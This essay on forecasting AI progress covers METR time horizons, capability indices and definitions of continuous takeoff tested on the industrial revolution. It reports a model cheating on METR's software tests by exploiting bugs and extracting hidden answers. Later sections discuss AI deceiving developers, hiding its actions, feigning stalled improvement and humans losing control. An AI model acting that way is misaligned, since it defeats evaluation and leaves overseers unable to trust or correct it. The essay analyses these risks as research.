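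For a forecast 20 years ahead, a five-year window gives 20 + 80 = 100, where the 80 comes from error in the estimated trend. A 16-year window reduces that term to 25 and the total to 45. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the total, so it falls by about a third.

A longer window helps like this only if the underlying rate is fairly stable, because older data would mislead if rates changed often. Farmer and Lafond found that errors fell with longer windows about as much as they would if rates were stable, and that the 16-year window did best of those they compared. Some of the trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. The actual errors were larger than the simple formula gives because good years tended to follow good years, but a version of the formula that allowed for this matched them well.

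Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper a year, and the method gave only about a 5% chance that their price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013. Expert opinion has a worse record in at least one case, the cost of American nuclear power, which forecasts underestimated by a factor of about three for several decades.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared cost forecasts that extend a trend over time with cost forecasts based on total production to date. The two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so using production instead of time rarely helped when a trend failed.

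This is the best evidence so far for extrapolating, but the sample makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones to drop. When forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted. They also note that computing has improved faster than exponentially over very long spans, so Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less.

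### Three trend windows for AI

The best-known trend in AI is the growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on software tasks and has AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person five hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

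METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 of its 33 models again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a measured horizon of 320 minutes.

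Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a working month. That is 31 times 320 minutes, or almost exactly five doublings. The table gives the dates for three trend windows, as well as the dates from METR's older tasks, on which Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes.

| Data used | Doubling time, new tasks | Working month reached | Doubling time, old tasks | Working month reached |
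|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | 196 days | August 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | 165 days | March 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | 109 days | June 2027 |

The choice of window moves the date by almost a year and a half. Changing the tasks moves the middle forecast by six months, although the models stayed the same. On the new tasks, METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but accepts that they probably measure a slightly different trend.

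The estimates for the two longer windows have been fairly stable since then. Poleg reports a later fit in *Old/New*, with a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. Starting 20% lower would add about a third of a doubling, or one to two months, to the time needed to reach a given level.

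Farmer and Lafond's results favor the longest window, but the technologies they studied had fairly stable rates of progress, and AI may not. AI Impacts' rule would favor a newer trend once two results in a row had beaten the old one. A third approach is to ask what caused the change. *METR time horizons now 10x year* connects the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding successful attempts. Companies had been raising their spending on it very quickly, but they can't do so for long once it takes up a sizable part of their computing budget, so the post predicts slower progress from 2026 or 2027. If that is right, the trend from the shortest window describes current progress well but would overestimate future progress if extended for several years.

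AI Impacts' thresholds are also a poor fit for a trend this fast. An overnight jump in the horizon from 320 minutes to a working month would have been astonishing, but it would have equalled only about 2.7 years of progress at the 196-day rate. AI Impacts requires ten years for even a moderate discontinuity. To reach that, the horizon would have had to grow about 400,000-fold, to tasks that take one person roughly a thousand years.

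### Why METR's tasks could not settle it

Results from early 2026 could in principle have shown which window was right. The table below extends each trend from Opus 4.5 and compares it with two later records. For Claude Mythos Preview, it uses the date in May when METR published the result.

| Model | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 7 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
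| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 10 hours | 13 hours | 19 hours | at least 16 hours |

Both results seem to favor the shorter windows. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so it includes all three forecasts. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

The ranges are so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the new task set nearly saturated. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours, a tenth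 of a working month, are unreliable.

In June 2026, cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, its horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those attempts. METR considers none of the figures reliable. The higher figure is well past a working month, and the gap between the two is more than four and a half doublings, almost the whole distance the forecaster wanted to predict.

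METR has since changed what it measures. In September 2026, it based the testing part of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But the human times for the longer tasks are estimates, and a new set of tasks may again change the trend as well as extend it.

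### Different measures, different trends

Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't depend on any one set of tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

The months since then are a fairly good test of those two rates. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Extending the earlier rate from GPT-5 would have given about 158.5, and the later rate about 166. So the newer trend held very well for a year, and the longer one was already out of date. (Epoch's data for finding the break ran to December 2025, so the test is not completely independent.)

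Scores rose much more dramatically over the same period on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in late July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, when it was run with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

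Part of the difference comes from the scale. A percentage score barely moves while a test is much too hard, rises quickly when models reach its level, and then flattens near 100%. Using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, partly corrects for this. If we crudely treat the ARC-AGI-3 score as a chance of success, the odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to late July and almost fourfold in the next six weeks. On this scale, progress was extremely fast but fairly steady, close to a tripling every month in both periods. Three points are too few to establish a trend, though, and nobody could have extrapolated this one in March. AI Impacts would not judge a new value with fewer than two earlier ones to compare it with.

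Some measures have improved much more slowly. Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what they can do without it. GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about three minutes without written reasoning, and the horizon of frontier models on this measure has doubled only about once a year since 2019. Much of the faster trend may therefore come from better use of written reasoning and tools, which could have a different limit.

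METR has also tried measuring progress in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed, then looked for the budget at which people become better value than an AI model. Across six models, that budget ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

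### Exponential or faster than exponential

The doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days get shorter as the window gets closer to the present. Superexponential progress, in which each doubling is quicker than the last, could produce this pattern, but so could a temporary burst or a single change of speed around 2024 followed by steady exponential growth. The same difficulty arises in choosing between Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve for world output.

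The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, used a superexponential curve as one possibility in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. One argument for such a curve is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require learning to plan. AI systems that speed up AI research would also shorten the doubling time. An infinite horizon is also less absurd than infinite output, since it would only mean that a model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length.

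METR fits an exponential instead. For AI models released from 2019 to March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off. It has seen no slowing, and without any, tiny changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. But the comparison ended before most of the recent fast results, so it is weaker evidence about the period in dispute.

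The curves are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose the next doubling after Opus 4.5 takes 131 days and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Five doublings (a working month) | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| Horizon in mid-2029 | about 5,500 hours | infinite |

The forecasts for a working month differ by only four months, but METR's range for Opus 4.5 alone, 170 to 729 minutes, covers about two doublings, or nine months at this rate. We can't tell from one new model which curve is right, but the curves imply completely different things only two years later.

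Early results counted against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate, while the curve reached four hours by the end of the year. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons was the same for Opus 4.5 as for GPT-5, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon that November was about an hour, and the curve was about two doublings too high. This is strong evidence against the curve's timing, but a slower superexponential curve could still fit.

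The ECI gives some support to the view that AI progress sped up only once. The index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which is little sign of further acceleration. This conclusion depends on the index's scale, because a point at the top may represent a larger practical improvement than a point lower down.

### How forecasters have done

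AI forecasters have erred in both directions, though the recent errors are mostly underestimates. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. A commenter on tdo's page observed that the scenario predicted a best score of 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual best score was about 75%, up from roughly 64% when the scenario came out, so progress was about half as fast as predicted.

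The opposite happened a few months later. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, reported that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, and by May it had measured a model at 16 hours or more. If those measurements are roughly right, the 2019 to 2025 trend was too slow.

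The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, also reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on tests. It is weaker evidence about the experts' forecasts for jobs or economic growth, which also depend on how useful the tested abilities turn out to be.

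The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that extending a steady line for another year or two often works, but doesn't show which height on the graph corresponds to an important change in the world (*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*).

In METR's November update, some abilities kept improving exponentially, but Newsroom America reports that models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, a small part of what AI researchers do, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

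## Definitions of continuous takeoff tested on the industrial revolution

A definition of continuous takeoff should make clear whether the industrial revolution, the best-recorded large acceleration so far, was continuous. The main definitions give different results, partly because the history is uncertain and partly because they measure different things.

### Barnett's two clauses

Barnett's 2019 definition of continuous takeoff has one clause about forecasts and another about projects. Whether the industrial revolution satisfies the first clause depends on which trend a forecaster might have extended.

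| Trend extended | Forecast and outcome | On trend? |
|---|---|---|
| English productivity, 1600–1800 | 10% growth from 1810 to 1860; the actual figure was 28% | No |
| World output, doubling every 200 years from 1765 | twofold growth by 1965; it grew 16-fold by 1960 | No |
| World output, each doubling half as long from 1765 | doublings ending in 1865, 1915 and 1940; they ended in 1860, 1900 and 1940 | Yes, until output failed to become infinite in 1965 |
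| Roodman's accelerating curve | output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of forecasts | Faster than expected, but within the range |
| Hanson's sequence of growth modes | another speedup of 100 times or more, at no predictable date | In size, but not in timing |

Two people could therefore agree that a takeoff will be "continuous" while one expects 3% growth and the other explosive growth. The clause can be applied only once someone specifies a trend.

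AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities can at least quantify the surprise. English productivity rose as much between 1810 and 1860 as it would have in about 123 years at the old rate. If 1860 is the next data point after 1810, the jump is 73 years of extra progress, which AI Impacts would call moderate.

The clause about projects can be tested without a trend. The industrial revolution satisfies the clause because no single workshop or firm produced it. This is less clear if a whole country counts as a "project", since Britain pulled well ahead of the world average in the nineteenth century.

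### New growth modes and clock time

Sammy Martin proposed a different test in 2020. By his definition, progress is discontinuous only if it switches to a new growth mode, which would show up as a sudden jump in what AI can do or in how fast it improves. Progress along a single accelerating curve is "continuous, but fast", however steep the curve becomes.

World output was one of Martin's examples. He noted that one could call its history continuous, because a single hyperbola fits it, or discontinuous, because the industrial revolution began abruptly on a scale of millennia. He chose "continuous", but anyone who accepts Hanson's account has to call it discontinuous, because that account treats industry as a new growth mode.

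A forecaster can use Martin's criterion without picking a trend, but a historian still has to settle whether growth changed its mode. Martin acknowledged in a later comment that the answer may depend on how one reads the historical trends. He also thought the distinction made more sense for predictions than for understanding the past. For AI, he suggested examining how systems improve. If systems below some level run out of improvements while systems above it keep finding more, progress has a real threshold. Historians have little evidence of this kind for 1750.

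The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoided both problems in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) by using clock time. He measured a takeoff from roughly human-level AI to AI far more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days.

Industrialization has no exact equivalent of "human level", so its start and end dates are debatable. But with any reasonable choice of dates it took at least decades, and the transition in Hanson's fitted model lasts about 430 years. The industrial revolution was therefore slow, whether or not anyone could have forecast it.

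The farming revolution was even slower by the same test, although it was the sharper break from earlier growth. Forecasters therefore can't use clock time to judge how surprising a change will be, but it does measure how long institutions have to react.

### Christiano's doublings

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defines slow and fast takeoff by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. If output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff to classify. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because AI that can make the economy grow by 50% a year should exist before AI that can make it grow by 100%, probably some years earlier.

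Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. The rule can therefore be scaled to any speed by requiring output to complete a doubling in 4n years or less before it first doubles in n years.

His own list of doublings passes the test. The doubling that came closest to failing ran from 1570 to 1765, before the factories. It took about 200 years, and the one before it took 600, a ratio of three. The next doubling took 100 years and ended in 1860, for a ratio of two. The one after that took 40 years, for a ratio of two and a half. No later ratio is above two.

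AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the rule at every date in a similar series, which also comes mostly from DeLong's estimates. Output failed the test twice, both times around the spread of farming:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC it doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, and a doubling within the previous 24,000 years seems unlikely. At the pace of growth just before then, one would have taken about 45,000 years.

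The industrial revolution isn't among the failures, which agrees with the calculation from Christiano's list. The page has a note that its spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong", so this is weaker confirmation than it looks.

If growth follows g = s·y^B, each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the next. The rule allows a ratio of up to 4, so a curve passes if B is 2 or less and fails if B is larger. Here are the results of applying Christiano's and Martin's criteria to the accounts of growth from earlier sections.

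| Account of growth | Length of a doubling compared with the next one | Christiano's rule | Martin's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's curve, B = 0.55 | 1.5 times | passes | continuous |
| Kremer's simplest model, B = 1 | 2 times | passes | continuous |
| Koppl and colleagues' combinations, B about 3 | 8 times | fails | continuous |
| Hanson's switch to industry | up to 4.8 times | narrowly fails | discontinuous |
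| Hanson's switch to farming | over 100 times | fails | discontinuous |

The two criteria give different results for Koppl and colleagues' model, in which the process of invention never changes but growth speeds up very steeply. Christiano's result is more useful to someone who wants to know how much notice to expect.

The figures for Hanson come from his fitted curve, which uses his estimates of how gradual or abrupt each change of mode was. On that curve, world output took about 633 years to double, then doubled again in about 133 years from around 1640. The limit for the earlier doubling is 532 years. The industrial revolution therefore passes on the output estimates but narrowly fails on one smooth curve fitted to similar estimates, which makes it close to a borderline case.

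Hanson's imagined transition of the 2040s is an equally close case. Output grows 1.96-fold in the four years before growth reaches 150% in 2045, slightly short of the doubling that Christiano's rule requires. A transition as abrupt as the one to farming would clearly fail the rule, because at today's pace it would last only two or three months.

Britain alone passes the test on total output. Crafts's growth rates imply a doubling time of about 100 years in 1700–1760 and about 53 years in 1780–1801. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of Christiano's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents a chart of British GDP as a smooth curve on which the industrial revolution is invisible. The chart is weaker evidence of continuity than it seems, because a curve shows no visible jump even when its growth rate doubles over a few decades.

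English productivity probably fails Christiano's test for continuous takeoff. It roughly doubled between 1600 and 1850, after at least three centuries in which Bouscasse and colleagues find no growth. To pass, it would have needed an earlier doubling that took no more than about 1,000 years, and nothing in their estimates suggests one. Christiano applied the test to output instead of productivity, and for Britain the result depends on which measure is used.

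### Smooth AI progress can fail the test

Christiano's rule can also fail when AI itself follows a steady trend. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy divided into an AI-driven part and everything else. The AI-driven part may grow smoothly for years while too small to affect the total, then soon dominate the economy.

A reply to the post considered a case where AI can fully replace human labor, so total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output, which, together with a little ordinary growth, had already doubled the total.

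The result depends heavily on the tripling. If AI output multiplies by r each year and the rest of the economy stands still, total output first doubles within a year when AI output is 1/(r − 2) times the output of the rest.

| AI output each year | AI's size compared with the rest when the one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output in the previous four years | Christiano's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
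| grows 2.5-fold | 200% | 2.9-fold | passes |
| grows 3-fold | 100% | 1.98-fold | passes with ordinary growth added |
| grows 4-fold | 50% | 1.5-fold | fails |
| grows 10-fold | 12.5% | 1.1-fold | fails |

AI output grows exactly exponentially in every row, so a forecaster tracking it would never see a departure from trend. A forecaster tracking world output would see a slow takeoff in the first two rows and a fast one in the last two. "Continuous" in Barnett's sense and "slow" in Christiano's are therefore different properties, although people often treat them as the same.

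### A smooth measure can always be found afterwards

Yudkowsky made a more general complaint in a September 2021 discussion, where he and Christiano argued over whether weaker versions of powerful AI would come first and already matter. He guaranteed that, however sudden the takeoff, someone could look back and find earlier systems that led up to it. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The process was "continuous on some level", but the result that mattered was abrupt.

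If some measure is always smooth, calling progress continuous rules nothing out. Steam engines illustrate this problem. The earliest were nearly useless, and for decades the engines that did work made sense only for pumping water out of coal mines. They became useful for locomotion around 1800. Yet the historian Henry Adams noticed that successive engines did more work with less coal, along a fairly regular curve. Someone who drew that curve in 1750 could have extended it correctly without knowing when steam engines would make railways possible.

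The same argument took place over language models. Barnett defended continuity, pointing out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a test of how well a program predicts the next piece of text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that a particular score on this test doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Gwern argued that a small improvement might separate a toy from a useful system, and that nobody knew beforehand where that point was. Yudkowsky compared the defense of continuity to a shell game, in which people see abilities jump, are told about a smooth trend in something else, and are then told to expect smooth progress in abilities too.

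Forecasters can also change the horizontal axis. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as a break in the trend. Christiano replied that progress in Go might look regular when plotted against research spending, because a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers. He may be right, but then forecasting progress also requires forecasting spending.

Christiano answered the shell game objection by offering to predict gradual progress in any measure Yudkowsky named, such as spending on AI or the jobs it does. This is a good answer because it lets the critic choose the measure. It also puts some pressure on Yudkowsky to name one, and he had few to offer because he expected regulation to keep AI from affecting the economy much before the end. They spent much of the discussion looking for something they would predict differently.

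Specifying the measure, the trend and the horizontal axis in advance makes the claim testable. Christiano's rule about doublings specifies all three, and it can fail, as AI Impacts found for farming.

Requiring people to name a measure in advance doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. It prevents them from choosing a convenient curve after the event, but they can still choose an unimportant one before it. Coal use, for example, would have passed every test of continuity that an eighteenth-century engineer could have set. A claim of continuity is informative only if the measure also has a known connection to what people are worried about, and for AI that connection is often the least certain part of the claim.

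### European conquest before the acceleration

Kokotajlo, who was corresponding author on AI Impacts' check on doublings, later argued that world output lacks this connection. He thinks the point that matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would lead to both this point and faster growth, but possibly through different advances and after different delays. Automating the world's work requires cheap AI, new factories and many new products, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to gain control of a government.

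He used European expansion as a precedent. By 1700, on his account, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. But world output in 1700 still looks on trend on a chart going back to antiquity, and growth did not visibly take off until around 1850. For the people the Europeans had conquered, the decisive change came before the economic one. Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years, far less time than it takes to transform a world economy.

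Christiano replied that European growth was already unusual by then. He cited estimates of the United Kingdom's population:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | about 500 years |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | about 180 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | about 92 years |

Even growth of 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, whereas common estimates put the world's actual growth closer to 50-fold. An observer watching the leading countries instead of the world would therefore have had some warning by 1700.

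Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure, and said the industrial revolution now supported his argument less than he had thought. He still held that the point of no return could come first. In his data, 1700 was the first date when an observer of world output might have concluded that a faster growth mode was starting, and the conquests had already happened by then.

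Christiano's figures weaken the example by showing that warning signs existed, but someone in Mexico in 1519 could not have used England's population growth to prepare for Cortés. The example is also a loose analogy for AI, as Kokotajlo himself said, because the conquerors relied on ships, weapons and politics rather than on the technologies that later raised output.

Another weakness of world output as a measure is that an enormous change in ability can produce a modest change in measured growth. Suppose AI makes half of all goods almost free and the other half only slightly cheaper. Measured output will then be almost the same whether the first half became 10 times or 10,000 times cheaper, because people will spend most of their money on the other half.

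### Warning, time and a balance of power

People want a continuous takeoff partly to see the danger coming, have time to respond, and keep any one actor from getting far ahead. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes between breaks in trend, the speed of progress, and clock time, and finds that these benefits depend on the three in different ways.

Continuous progress doesn't always give people better warning. If progress is smooth and slow for long enough, people may get used to each change and fail to notice how far AI has come. A sudden jump shortly before AI becomes dangerous might alarm them more effectively, though perhaps too late. People's ability to respond depends mostly on how much calendar time they have, though slightly less capable AI systems may help them do research quickly. Whether one actor can dominate depends on how far behind its rivals are. Even with smooth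 progress, a company that keeps its work secret for a few months could gain a decisive lead if it makes enough progress in that time.

Continuity helps most directly with supervision, which was Barnett's reason for valuing it. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that continuity guarantees systems between harmless and dangerous, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Developers who test for deception during training could notice the first clumsy attempts and stop. The post adds that continuity "does not imply safety", because people could control every individual system and still lose control of the world the systems create together.

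Yudkowsky doubts that intermediate systems would reveal themselves. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions might get caught, so it would have a reason to wait, while one that could hide everything would have a reason to act. The ability to deceive would then increase smoothly without producing a series of gradually worsening incidents.

In the comments on *Continuity Assumptions*, one reader imagined a new algorithm that reached the level of a preschool child after 24 hours of training and superintelligence after another 24. The reader saw no practical difference between this continuous progress and a jump. The post's author replied that developers with good oversight could halt training at about human level. Another reader answered that the AI might pretend to have stopped improving. The author's reply seems right in principle, but it depends on developers having built fast monitoring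 beforehand, which continuity doesn't guarantee.

A takeoff can be exactly on trend and still provide none of the three benefits. Suppose the ability of a company's AI doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before. Anyone who knows the pattern can predict every doubling. If output followed ability, the takeoff would also easily pass Christiano's scaled rule, since each doubling takes only twice as long as the next. The first five doublings take 23 months and a week, but the next ten all happen within the following 23 days and multiply ability by about 1,000.

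If the company uses its newest models only for its own research, outsiders see little of this and get no warning. Even if they see it, a government can't respond in 23 days. A rival 23 days behind ends up about 1,000 times less capable, though being that close would be an excellent position in most industries.

Christiano's original numbers protect against this better than the scaled version does. A complete four-year doubling means four years of growth averaging 19% a year, which nobody could miss. A four-day doubling before a one-day doubling would satisfy the scaled rule, so that rule doesn't guarantee time to respond. Scaling is still necessary for judging history, because past growth was so slow.

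Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the benefits themselves. He asks whether small failures come before catastrophic ones, whether the leading AI systems differ from one another, whether people are worried, whether progress is spread across many projects, and whether the world has already become strange. He admits that these conditions are hard to measure. They and a gradual acceleration in economic growth can each occur without the other. New products may take years to reach the market, so growth might jump from 3% to 300% after a long period of public alarm and many small failures. A government project might also build one extremely expensive system that gains control early, while the economy goes on to double in four years before it doubles in one.

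### A twofold speed-up needs a baseline

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, uses a threshold of a sustained twofold speed-up driven by AI. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano had proposed a similar marker, the point at which AI doubles the speed of AI research as a whole, after allowing for every real bottleneck. He thought the next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three months.

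This kind of threshold measures research more directly than world output does, and developers could detect it sooner. But whether progress has sped up twofold depends on the baseline. Epoch's index of AI capability has risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. To double the pace since then, it would have to rise by about 30 points a year.

A moving baseline causes a different problem. If progress becomes 1.5 times faster every year and developers always compare it with the previous year, they will never record a twofold speed-up, even though progress will be five times as fast after four years.

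The speed-up also has to be caused by AI, and checking this requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without it. Suppose growth in computing power slows enough to halve the pace of progress, but AI assistance doubles it again. The capability index would stay on trend even though AI had caused a twofold speed-up. Companies could also double the pace without any contribution from AI, by hiring more people and buying more chips.

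Whether growth in the industrial revolution sped up enough to pass a twofold threshold depends on the baseline and the measure. English productivity growth became two and a half times faster after 1810, which is above the threshold, but growth in total British output became 1.9 times faster during the eighteenth century, which is just below it. Measured from the zero productivity growth before 1600, any growth would be an infinite speed-up.
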